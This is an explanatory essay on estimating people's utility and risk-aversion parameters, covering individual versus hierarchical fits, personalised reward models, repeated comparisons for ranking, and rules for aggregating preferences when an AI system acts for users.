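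This correction also affects the psychological conclusions. The best four-parameter function has only one weight for inequality, so it can't represent the finding that people mind being ahead more than being behind. That finding may still be correct, but the ranking of functions doesn't strongly support it.

The ranking also can't establish that one formula suffices for everyone, a question Stanley and colleagues raise. They let the parameters differ between people but chose the formula by its total fitting error across all 73 participants. Suppose one formula fits 20 people better than its rival by 5 points each and fits the other 53 worse by 1 point each. Its total error is 47 points lower, even though the rival describes nearly three-quarters of the participants better.

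## Data and tests that could support one parameterisation

People can differ widely and still share the same value of a parameter that a researcher has fixed. Fifty people could all have an η of 1 in multiplicative gambles while varying greatly in how consistently they choose. To defend a fixed η, a researcher has to show that people's differences come from something other than η, or that their differences in η are too small to matter. Showing either requires several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

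### Three ways to fit people who differ

An individual fit finds the η and β that make one person's choices most probable, and the interval of η values compatible with those choices.

The main weakness is that this takes a lot of data. If wealth is measured as a multiple of a person's current wealth and their β is 10, they will accept a fair coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 about 62% of the time if their η is 0, and about 37% of the time if it is 1. If the researcher already knows β and every gamble is close to the person's point of indifference, the 95% interval for η is about ±0.5 after 60 choices, ±0.3 after 160 and ±0.2 after 380. Someone half as consistent, with a β of 5, would need four times as many choices for the same precision. Real experiments are less favourable, so their intervals will usually be wider.

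Hierarchical models, which do the partial pooling in the Copenhagen experiments, borrow information from other people:

1. The researcher assumes that everyone's η comes from one distribution, usually a bell curve with an unknown mean and standard deviation.
2. The model estimates both numbers from all the choices, allowing for the spread that chance alone would produce.
3. It then combines each person's own estimate with the group mean, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

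If η has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across the group, a person whose own choices suggest an η of 2 with a standard error of 0.4 gets a combined estimate of 1.5. With a standard error of 0.8 the estimate would be 1.2, and with 0.2 it would be 1.8.

These combined estimates make people look too similar. In the same group, with a standard error of 0.4 for everyone, individual fits would have a standard deviation of about 0.57 and the combined estimates one of about 0.28, while the true figure is 0.4. A researcher measuring how much people differ should therefore report the model's estimate of the standard deviation instead of plotting either set of estimates. The assumption of a bell curve can also be wrong. If half the group has an η of 0 and the other half an η of 2, the model pulls everybody's estimate towards 1, even though nobody has that value.

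Simpler methods can also restrain individual estimates. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to clinicians' judgements with two extra parameters for each clinician. The researchers penalised extreme values and confined one parameter to between −3 and 3 and the other to between 0.5 and 2. They wanted to remove a little noise while keeping most of the differences between clinicians, which they believed were largely legitimate. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a language-model training method called MixDPO learns a distribution of preference sensitivities across the population.

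Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the choice between shared and personal models as a bias-variance trade-off. A shared model is biased because people differ, and a personal one is less precise because it has less data. Suppose people's utility differences between two responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, β is 1 and most choices are fairly close to even. An individual estimate then has a typical error of about 2/√n after n answers.

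| Answers per person | Typical error with one value for all | With individual fits | With a hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Individual fits overtake the shared value after 16 answers. In general, the break-even point is 4 divided by the variance between people, so it would be 100 answers if the standard deviation were 0.2. These figures are for a single pair of responses. A reward model with many features needs more data because it must estimate a coefficient for each one.

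Mixture models replace the bell curve with a few types of people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use one to train a separate language model for each type:

1. The developer chooses the number of types and gives each an equal share of the population.
2. For each annotator, the algorithm calculates the probability of belonging to each type, given all of that annotator's choices.
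3. It sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities. It also retrains each type's model on everyone's choices, with each annotator counting in proportion to their probability of being that type.
4. It repeats the previous two steps.

Suppose two types of people are equally common, and the first picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time while the second does so 30% of the time. Someone who picks the longer answer in a single choice has a 73% chance of being the first type. That probability rises to 84% after three longer answers in four choices, and to above 99% after twelve in sixteen.

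The algorithm will sort people into types even if no distinct types exist. If preferences form a continuous range, a two-type model will split it in two, and the developer may mistake the halves for natural groups. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number of types as a setting to tune.

Some types are also hard to tell apart. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) gives conditions for recovering the share of each type in a population with two types of risk preference. One condition, which researchers can check against their data, is that the offers that would leave one type indifferent between certain options must not leave the other type indifferent too. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two simulated annotators without knowing who gave which answer, but only after assuming the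 correct model of how they behaved.

### Four tests of a fixed value

If everyone has an η of 1, about 95% of people's individual 95% intervals should contain 1. A high percentage supports the fixed value only if the intervals are narrow, because wide intervals can contain 1 even when people's true values differ from it. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single value describes many people poorly. With a standard error of 1 for each person, 92% of the intervals would still contain 1. The figure drops to 62% with a standard error of 0.25 and 30% with one of 0.1.

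A researcher can instead set a tolerance around 1 beforehand and count the people whose whole interval falls within it. With intervals of ±0.2 and a tolerance of ±0.3, only 68% of people would pass this test even if everyone's η were exactly 1. The intervals should come from individual fits, because a hierarchical model pulls individual estimates towards the group mean, which may be the value being tested.

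Another test is to fit every other part of the model to some of the participants and then predict the choices of the rest. The predictions should be scored on individual choices, because predictions of the average can be misleading. Suppose half the population has an η of 0, the other half has an η of 1 and everyone has a β of 10. A model that gives everyone an η of 0.5 correctly predicts that new people will accept the coin toss 50% of the time on average, but it is no better than guessing for any one of them. The test also needs choices for which the candidate values give different predictions, and the experiment by Meder and colleagues had few of these.

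Comparing the fixed-parameter model with one that lets the parameter vary between people shows how much the fixed value leaves out. The researcher fits both models to part of each person's data and predicts the rest, which avoids having to decide how heavily to penalise the extra parameters. In the same population, a model given each person's η would predict acceptance rates of 62% and 37%. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) would be 0.66 instead of 0.69. Over 100 choices, this difference would typically make a person's answers about 25 times as probable under that model as under the fixed one.

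The fixed model in this comparison must give everyone exactly the same value. The growth model that Meder and colleagues tested did not do this. The fixed and varying models may also tie because there is too little data. In the table above, with eight answers per person, a hierarchical model reduced the typical error only from 0.50 to 0.41, a difference that a small study could easily miss.

The hardest test is to predict choices in a new condition before running it. Different combinations of η and β can fit choices on some coin tosses equally well but predict very different choices on another. A researcher who fits the parameters to the first kind and publishes a prediction for the second before offering it runs a real risk of being wrong. The prediction should cover individuals as well as the average, and the researcher should specify in advance what result would count as a failure.

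Skjold and colleagues published their plan in advance, but they tested the same two kinds of gamble as the earlier experiment. A third kind, partly additive and partly multiplicative, would test the parameter mapping more strictly. Researchers should also compare the mapping with a rival model in which each person keeps their own level of caution and everyone shifts by the same amount. For the five people whose η rose by exactly 1, that model fits better than a shared value does.

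A fixed value can fail some of these tests and still be useful. If the intervals show clear differences between people but no alternative predicts new people's choices better, the value is a reasonable default for new people but a poor choice for anyone whose answers the developer already has.

### How many repeats a ranking needs

Developers who only want to rank options by population-average utility don't need an accurate estimate for each person, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average if they are equally likely. But they do need some people to answer more than once, because Gölz and colleagues proved that one comparison per person may not identify the best option, however many people take part.

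Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many repeats are enough. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, which the analyst knows. The analyst draws a person and a task at random, picks two language models and asks the person to compare them on that task several times. Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

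The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood, cap the estimate at ±1 because no true difference can be larger, and average the results. If someone's true difference is 1, the cap lowers every overestimate to 1 but keeps every underestimate, which biases the estimate downward. With β = 1, the average estimate for such people is about 0.08 too low after 100 answers each and about 0.04 too low after 400. Halving the bias takes four times as many repeats, and adding people doesn't reduce it. The bias has to be smaller than Δ to guarantee the right ranking, so the number of repeats needed grows as 1/Δ².

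In one of their simulated populations, the bias can reverse the ranking. About a third of people value model A 1 unit more than model B, and the rest value B 0.49 units more than A. Model A is better on average by 0.015, but the cap mostly affects the people who strongly prefer A. With 32 answers to each comparison, the method failed to recover the correct ranking in all 4,000 simulations, even with ten million draws of a person and a task.

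Aiyer and Shao avoid the bias by writing the utility difference as a sum. If p is the probability that a person picks A over B, then β times their utility difference is

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The person picks A twice in a row with probability p² and three times in a row with probability p³, so an analyst with d repeats can estimate the first d terms without bias. If the person picks A in W of the d answers, the estimate is (H_W − H_(d−W))/β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0. With β = 1, the estimate is 0.83 for three out of four and 2.08 for four out of four. Maximum likelihood without a cap gives an infinite value for four out of four.

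Each missing term is smaller than the last by at least a constant factor, so each extra repeat removes a similar proportion of the remaining bias, and the number of repeats needed grows only as log(1/Δ). For a person with a true difference of 1, the average estimate is 0.46 with one answer, 0.89 with four and above 0.99 with twelve. Aiyer and Shao also proved that no method can improve on this logarithmic rate. The answers determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, and two populations can match on all of these but differ in which model has the higher average utility.

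The difference between the methods was large when Aiyer and Shao varied Δ in a highly divided population. Their figures are approximate because they tried a fixed list of values for the number of repeats.

| Smallest gap Δ | Repeats with capped averaging | Repeats with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 |

These numbers assume an unlimited supply of people. In a simulation using data from LM Arena, a website where users compare two language models' responses to a prompt, Δ was 0.005 and each comparison had 32 answers. The method based on the sum found the right ranking 60% of the time with 100,000 draws of a person and a task, and 99.95% of the time with a million. A variant that collects a random number of answers per comparison needed about two answers per comparison on average, so a study may need a very large number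 of people but only a few answers from each.

Existing data often lack even these few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena's January 2024 dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Those votes may not be repeats, since a user can vote on different prompts and models.

This may matter less in practice than the worst case suggests. In the Arena-based simulation, with unlimited people and the real mix of prompts, a single answer per comparison was enough to recover the ranking. Capped averaging needed 96 answers only after the researchers changed the mix to make the problem as hard as possible. They also rescaled the utilities and set the averages themselves, so the result doesn't measure what Arena's users value.

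The theory depends on repeated answers being independent, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it. It also depends on everyone having the same β, because repeated answers can't separate a person's consistency from the strength of their preferences.

### Questions that reveal types

Collecting a different kind of answer can be more useful than collecting more answers of the same kind. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one binary comparison from each person can't identify the types in a population, even with infinitely many people. In their proof, half the population has one set of preferences and the other half has exactly the opposite, so choices between any two options split 50:50 whether the preferences are strong or weak.

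One choice per person among three options can help distinguish opposed preferences from indifference. Suppose people choose between a short, a medium and a long answer. Half gain b units of utility with each step up in length, and the other half lose b units. Each person chooses according to the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model. If b is 2, only 12% choose the medium answer. If b is 0.5, 31% do, and if everyone is indifferent, 33% do. All three populations would split evenly on every pair of answers.

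Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a general theorem from econometrics, which shows that such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences, given infinitely many people, enough variety in the options and utilities that are weighted sums of known features. The theorem doesn't identify which type a particular person belongs to. It also assumes that the choice rule is correct. If people pick the medium answer because it lies between two extremes (the compromise effect from consumer research), an analyst using this method would underestimate the strength of their preferences about length.

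It also helps to ask each person the same question more than once and to let people abstain. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50:50 split could come from people who all choose at random, from two firmly opposed camps or from people who have no preference but must give an answer. They prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first, personalise in the second and ask more questions in the third. A developer who doesn't know which case applies needs both repeated answers, which reveal how much of the disagreement persists, and an option to abstain, which reveals how many people have no preference.

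They also calculated how much data would guarantee the right decision with 95% confidence. For one pair of responses and the settings in their simulations, the formula gives about 36,000 single answers, 9,100 people who answer twice and 570 answers with the option to abstain. These are cautious upper limits. In the simulations, 512 single answers and up to 64 of each of the other kinds were enough to recover the right decision reliably. Their data were synthetic, and repeat answers were designed to be independent.

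Response times may also help, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a model that uses a new person's comparisons to predict their next choice without further training. With binary choices alone, its predictions for some new people remained biased even after unlimited comparisons, and adding response times removed the bias. They describe the bias as a fundamental limit of binary data, but their proof concerns a simplified one-layer model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, fitting one person's choices separately can recover that person's coefficients from enough varied comparisons.

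### What personalised reward models gain

Personalisation helps only when people want different things. Ann and Ben pick A over B 95% and 51% of the time, so personalisation can't improve on always offering them A. In the chatbot style example, with its mild majority and strong minority, always using the new style would match people's choices about 52% of the time, while giving each group the style it usually prefers would match about 81%.

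*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can learn such differences from a few answers. The model first uses many raters' comparisons to learn features that matter to people in general. For a new person, it keeps those features fixed and learns only how much weight that person gives to each, which is much easier than learning a reward function from scratch. The experiments used 10 to 90 comparisons per person.

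Each of 120 simulated raters compared responses using their own weights for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. GPT-4 had scored the responses on these qualities. When most raters cared mainly about one quality, their preferences overlapped a great deal, and an ordinary reward model predicted the preferences of two of three new raters about as well as the personalised one. Personalisation clearly helped with the third, whose preferences were less typical.

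When the researchers created raters in opposing groups, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to chance because the raters' answers contradicted one another. The personalised model performed roughly as well as before. Given ten comparisons from each new person, it predicted two of the three better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did with the same examples in a prompt, and it matched them on the third.

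In another experiment, the raters cared about simple properties such as a response's length and number of adjectives. The personalised model predicted new people's preferences with 80% to 90% accuracy. After 30 comparisons, the researchers used it to pick the best of 40 responses for each prompt. For one of the new people, its choice was better than the ordinary model's 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

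Barreto and colleagues also used eight publicly available reward models as raters, to get closer to real human preferences. With enough examples, personalisation matched or beat the ordinary model for all eight. But the researchers had removed the examples on which nearly all eight agreed, leaving 401 of 985 test examples, so the gain on ordinary prompts would probably be smaller. The best comparison with real people here is PRISM-X, in which individual tuning had only a marginal advantage over pooled tuning. Personalisation can therefore help a lot when disagreements are strong and stable, but it isn't clear how often chatbot users disagree in this way.

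### The cost of one value for everyone

A person with η = 0 values the gamble that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 at 1.05 times current wealth and wants to accept it. A person with η = 1 values it at 0.95 times current wealth and wants to decline. If a developer averages the two values and sets η to 0.5, the gamble is worth about 1.00 times current wealth, and the system is nearly indifferent between accepting and declining, even though both people have clear and opposite preferences.

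If both have 1,000 points, accepting leaves the cautious person worse off by the equivalent of about 51 points, and declining leaves the other person worse off by 50. No single policy avoids this loss. Deciding by coin toss only splits it, so that each person loses about 25 points on average. Using each person's own η removes it.

Classifying people also requires asking them questions, and the number needed depends on β. With a β of 10, the developer would need about 40 answers to questions like this one to classify people correctly 95% of the time. With a β of 50, one answer would classify them correctly about 93% of the time. Asking 40 questions may be worthwhile for a system that will manage someone's savings for years, but hardly for one that will make a single decision.

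The disagreement depends on the size of the stakes. At a tenth of the stakes, the gamble multiplies wealth by 1.05 or 0.96. The person with η = 0 values it at 1.005 times current wealth and the person with η = 1 at 1.004 times, so both accept, as would a system with η = 0.5. Many larger gambles are also so good or so bad that everyone makes the same choice. A wrong η causes a significant loss only when the stakes are large and the gamble's switching point lies between the system's η and the person's.

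A fixed value is sensible when developers have few answers from each person and mistakes do little harm, or when people differ so little that individual estimates would add more error than they remove. A developer who expects to learn more about each user can start everyone at the group mean and use a hierarchical model to adjust each person's value as their answers come in.

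## From how people choose to what a system should optimise

Suppose a developer has collected so many answers that it knows every user's utility function exactly. Premise 4 would still be open, because a system that predicts people's choices perfectly does not have to make the same choices on their behalf. "The right utility" can mean any of three things:

- the utility function that best predicts someone's choices
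- the one a system should maximise when it acts for that person
- the one a system should maximise when it acts for many people at once.

Predicting new choices tests whether a utility parameterisation describes how people choose, but not whether a system should optimise it. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would turn down one such bet but be more willing to accept a hundred of them. The hundred bets gain $12,500 on average, with only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. If a system faced the bets one at a time and copied what its user would do each time, it would predict every choice correctly but decline all hundred bets, even if the user wanted them as a package.

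Knowing what serves each person doesn't settle the third question either. If a new chatbot style helps one user and annoys another, more data about their choices won't show whose interests should prevail.

A utility function can also predict behaviour badly and still be sensible for a system to use. Clatterbuck and colleagues regard decision theories as idealised accounts of how to choose well, and doubt that any of them describes real behaviour accurately. They note, for instance, that the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain with a single utility curve. A developer who adopts a theory because it is a good guide to choice doesn't need premises 1 to 3.

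### What annotators' answers are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely make clear what annotators' judgements are meant to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles for these judgements, and the case for averaging them is different in each.

Annotators may simply apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, this way. When hiring, they marked down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, disagreement counts as error, and taking the majority answer is a reasonable way to reduce it, but the designers can overrule the majority whenever they think it has misunderstood what they want.

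Annotators may instead provide evidence about something the designers don't know. If the question has a factual answer, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, disagreement again means somebody is wrong, but the majority can be more reliable than its members. If eleven annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and make independent errors, the majority is right 92% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time, so the developer needs annotators who know the subject.

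The developer may also want to know what a community thinks. If 60% of people find a word offensive, the developer needs that percentage, and a majority label of "offensive" would hide the 40% who disagree. The sample also has to be representative, and removing annotators who disagree with the rest would bias it.

In the third role, annotators have authority to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks those decisions are mistaken. This role suits questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no independent standard settles. Coyne also assigns to it the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. Who won is a factual matter, but whether the chatbot should answer or decline is partly a political decision.

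When people with authority disagree, they have to settle the matter, usually by majority rule. People who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win others. Someone in the minority on every question has much less reason to accept the results, so Coyne leaves room for giving some groups extra weight.

One objection is that developers hire the annotators, write the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. But the comparison works only if the annotators are a random or representative group and the developer accepts their decisions. Coyne acknowledges that developers rarely make this commitment explicit. If a company claimed public authority for its annotators but overruled them whenever it liked, it would be shifting responsibility to them while keeping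 control.

Mixing the roles can produce disagreement. Annotators who must judge whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators agree so little. If so, some of the spread in feedback on chatbots comes from people answering different questions, rather than from noise or differences in taste.

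The Copenhagen risk experiments provided evidence about how people choose between gambles. The researchers didn't ask participants how a system should handle other people's money, or select them to decide that for others. Developers are therefore not obliged to build systems around the participants' average η, however precisely the researchers measured it.

### Harsanyi's argument for average utility

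Average utility has served as a yardstick for pooled reward models, but it needs a defence of its own. The best-known defence is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the argument before criticising its use in AI. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each person's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them.
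- The system's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the system.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

It follows that the system's utility for any outcome x must be a weighted sum of people's utilities,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where the weights are the same for every outcome.

The conditions exclude, for example, a system that scores every outcome by its lowest utility. Suppose policy P has a utility of 1 for one person and 0 for another, policy Q has the reverse, and policy R has 0.4 for both. Both people would rather toss a coin between P and Q, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, than have R for certain. The system scores P and Q at 0, so the toss also scores 0. R scores 0.4, so the system picks it against both people's wishes.

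The system could instead work out each person's expected utility first and then take the lower one, which gives the toss a score of 0.5. It would agree with the two people, but it would value a toss between P and Q more highly than either P or Q, which expected utility theory forbids. Someone who thinks a fair toss is better than giving one person the benefit outright can reasonably reject that part of the theory.

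Without the condition about probabilities, two people might both favour a bet with each other only because each expects to win, and the system would have to respect their agreement even though at least one of them is mistaken.

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, since the theorem doesn't imply them. He imagined someone who must choose a policy without knowing which member of society they will be, with an equal chance of being each. That person maximises expected utility by choosing the policy with the highest average utility. But equal weights mean little until everyone's utilities are on a common scale, which choices alone don't supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy, such as judging that one person's severe illness matters more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. But they argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification, which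 utility theory can't provide.

The first condition is also doubtful as a description of real people. Most participants in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox broke the axioms. People whose η changes with the type of gamble may have no single utility function for wealth that a system could add up. A defender can fairly reply that the theorem concerns the preferences people would have if they reasoned well, but then a developer can't simply infer the utilities in the sum from observed choices.

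The developer must also decide which preferences to include. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, but annotators may report something else. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Averaging the answers is a good way to estimate users' enjoyment but a poor way to decide whether the chatbot should generate the stories, because the stories' authors also have a claim.

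### Average, majority and worst-off

The choice of rule can matter even when everyone's utilities are known and comparable. Suppose three people belong to a pension scheme that must put all its money in one fund.

| Fund | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Balanced | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Bonds | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 | 1 |

Shares have the highest average utility. Bonds win a majority vote against either alternative, since Sam and Tess prefer them to both. The balanced fund is best for whoever is worst off. A pooled reward model would rank bonds highest because they win the most comparisons.

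The main attraction of the average is that it counts how much each person gains or loses. Moving from bonds to shares lowers Sam's and Tess's utilities by 3 each and raises Ruth's by 9. This also makes the average sensitive to the scale of each person's utilities. If Ruth's were half as large, bonds would have the highest average.

Majority rule needs no common scale, so halving Ruth's utilities doesn't change the result. It also treats people equally in a way that they can easily check. But it ignores how much more Ruth cares about the decision than the others do. If the same three people vote on every investment and Ruth always loses, the fairness argument for majority rule becomes weak.

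The worst-off rule guarantees everyone at least 3, but its choice depends on where zero is set on each person's utility scale. It can also require a large sacrifice for a small improvement. Moving from shares to the balanced fund gives Sam and Tess 1 more each but takes 6 from Ruth. Prioritarianism is a compromise that gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off but still counts everyone else's.

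Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule that a system applies to its data from the goal that the rule serves. A developer can support average utility as an ideal and still have good reasons not to average the data. Such a developer might give most weight to the annotators directly affected by a certain kind of abuse, because they know more about the harm. If most annotators don't notice an antisemitic trope, averaging everyone's answers equally could train a chatbot to repeat it. In the copyright example, a developer might give authors a veto, either out of respect for their rights or because everyone would accept the veto after thinking it through.

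### When people can have different things

The conflict in the pension scheme exists only because its members must share a fund. If they could choose separately, Ruth would pick shares and the others would pick bonds. The average utility would rise to 7 and the lowest to 5, and nobody would prefer another fund. Under all three rules, this arrangement is better than sharing a fund.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, applies this argument to chatbots. If 60% of users want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will serve the 60% and fail the rest, even though giving one person their preferred style harms no one else. Users in the minority on formality, detail and tone are badly served on all three. Gârbacea also sees personalisation as a matter of fairness, since annotators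 come mostly from educated, English-speaking, Western populations, and of autonomy, since it lets users decide for themselves what counts as helpful.

Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making the service worse for anyone else. That is true if the system knows what each person wants, but if it has only a few noisy answers, it may give a user with ordinary tastes something worse than the average model would. The argument is strongest for differences that are large, stable and easy to state, such as whether someone is a doctor or a patient.

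Another objection is that a system that knows a person's values and weaknesses can manipulate that person or surround them with opinions they already hold. It may also satisfy their present preferences so well that they never reconsider them. Gârbacea replies that averaging has a similar drawback because it pushes everyone towards the same norms, and proposes letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. This would help with mistakes and privacy, but it would do less for someone who is content with the preferences the system has encouraged.

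Gârbacea would let users set style, tone and level of detail, but not factual accuracy, safety-critical information or the treatment of other people. Personalisation on value-laden and sensitive topics would be allowed only with safeguards. These boundaries apply to everybody, so setting them requires the kind of collective decision that personalisation was supposed to avoid. Gârbacea proposes public deliberation and a way to contest the results. Some systems also make decisions that can't differ from person to person. For example, a system that distributes electricity across a grid has to follow a single plan, however accurately it models each household's preferences.

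### Whose attitude to risk?

A system that acts under uncertainty has some attitude to risk, even if nobody chose it. It could adopt its user's attitude, the population's typical one or a neutral one. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the philosopher Johanna Thoma's distinction between three views about taking risks for someone else. On the deferential view, you should adopt the other person's attitude. On the permissive view, you may use any reasonable attitude, including your own. On the third view, you must use one particular attitude, whatever either of you prefers.

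The choice depends partly on why risk matters to the user. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a very risky bet, and the bet pays off. If the client was cautious only in order to have enough money, they have lost nothing. If they also cared about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has deprived them of something they valued. The client would have declined the bet in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices which is true.

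Clatterbuck and colleagues find deference most plausible when a system represents its user, for example by arranging meetings in their name. For a more tool-like system, they think the developer could set the attitude to risk or let users choose from several. They compare this with investment funds. In one broker's illustration based on 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44%. People can choose between these without knowing what η means.

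Deference also has practical and moral limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues think risk parameters from hypothetical lotteries are too sensitive to stakes and context to be a good basis for training. They would start by sorting users into broad categories by their self-reported willingness to take risks in general. They would also stop a system from taking reckless risks with other people's safety. Otherwise, a self-driving car might break the speed limit to reduce the chance of being late if its owner hates lateness.

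Even private choices can eventually affect other people. If many systems take more risk than people usually do, they may drive up prices and force cautious people to take similar risks to keep up.

The population's typical attitude to risk is a reasonable guess when the developer knows nothing about a user. In lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse. A cautious default would therefore be wrong for 19% to 44% of participants. Once the system knows what these people want, they have no reason to accept caution just because most people are cautious.

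The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most risk-averse one within reason, which is more cautious than the typical person's. For example, a driver needs the passengers' permission to take them in a car with broken seat belts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this approach counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of missing a gain.

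Extreme caution can leave some users much worse off. Suppose reasonable values of η run from 0 to 2, and a system must decide whether to accept a coin toss that would turn its user's 1,000 points into either 2,000 or 600. A system following Buchak's rule assumes η = 2 and declines. This spares a user with η = 2 the equivalent of a 77-point loss, but it deprives a user with η = 1 of the equivalent of a gain of about 95 points, and a user with η = 0 of a gain of 300. The rule is easier to defend for seat belts, because going without one risks a life to save a few minutes.

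The case for risk neutrality (η = 0) is strongest when a system makes many small decisions, as with the hundred bets. But repetition favours η = 0 there only because the bets add or subtract fixed sums. When gains and losses multiply wealth, η = 1 gives the fastest growth. This argument for the parameter mapping depends on the mathematics and on wanting long-run growth, so it would be just as good if the Copenhagen participants had chosen differently. It has little force for someone making a single large decision, or for someone who would accept slower growth for less worry.

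### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a system should aim to satisfy preferences, which most of these proposals assume. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so preferences are useful evidence about what matters to someone but aren't what a system should ultimately pursue.

People can't always rank their options. Someone may find two careers impossible to compare, but a utility function has to put one above the other or make them exactly equal. Preferences also change, sometimes for reasons other than learning. A person living under oppression may stop wanting what they cannot have. A system could predict that person's choices very well and satisfy their remaining preferences, yet do little for them.

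A common reply is that a system should satisfy informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew more and thought harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It handles mistakes, such as a false belief about the odds of a gamble. It doesn't help when someone's values change, for example after they adopt a new way of life, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed than the other.

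They also accept that learning a reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. A system that does only one such task can use a single scale without much danger. The objection applies mainly to general assistants that help someone with many parts of life over a long period.

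For those, they propose standards that fit the system's role. A good assistant would be open about what it doesn't know, help people think through hard choices without pretending to have the answer, and refuse to harm others. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, since annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than report what they personally want. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards, which would vary between systems.

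People may not agree on the standards a system should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers can use standards people would accept if they negotiated, and that those who disagree can use separate systems where the effects on others are small. They also expect people to agree on minimum standards more easily than on one scale for ranking every outcome. This expectation is plausible, but the appeal to hypothetical negotiation is weaker, because a developer has to predict the result of a negotiation that never took place and could easily predict one that suits the developer.

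Standards for a role also leave some of the earlier questions unanswered. A standard for financial advisers has to address how much risk to take with a client's money. It might require the system to ask about the client's attitude to risk, explain the likely losses and refuse extreme bets. Its negotiators could use data on η to help decide what counts as extreme, but they would also have to consider how much clients can afford to lose.
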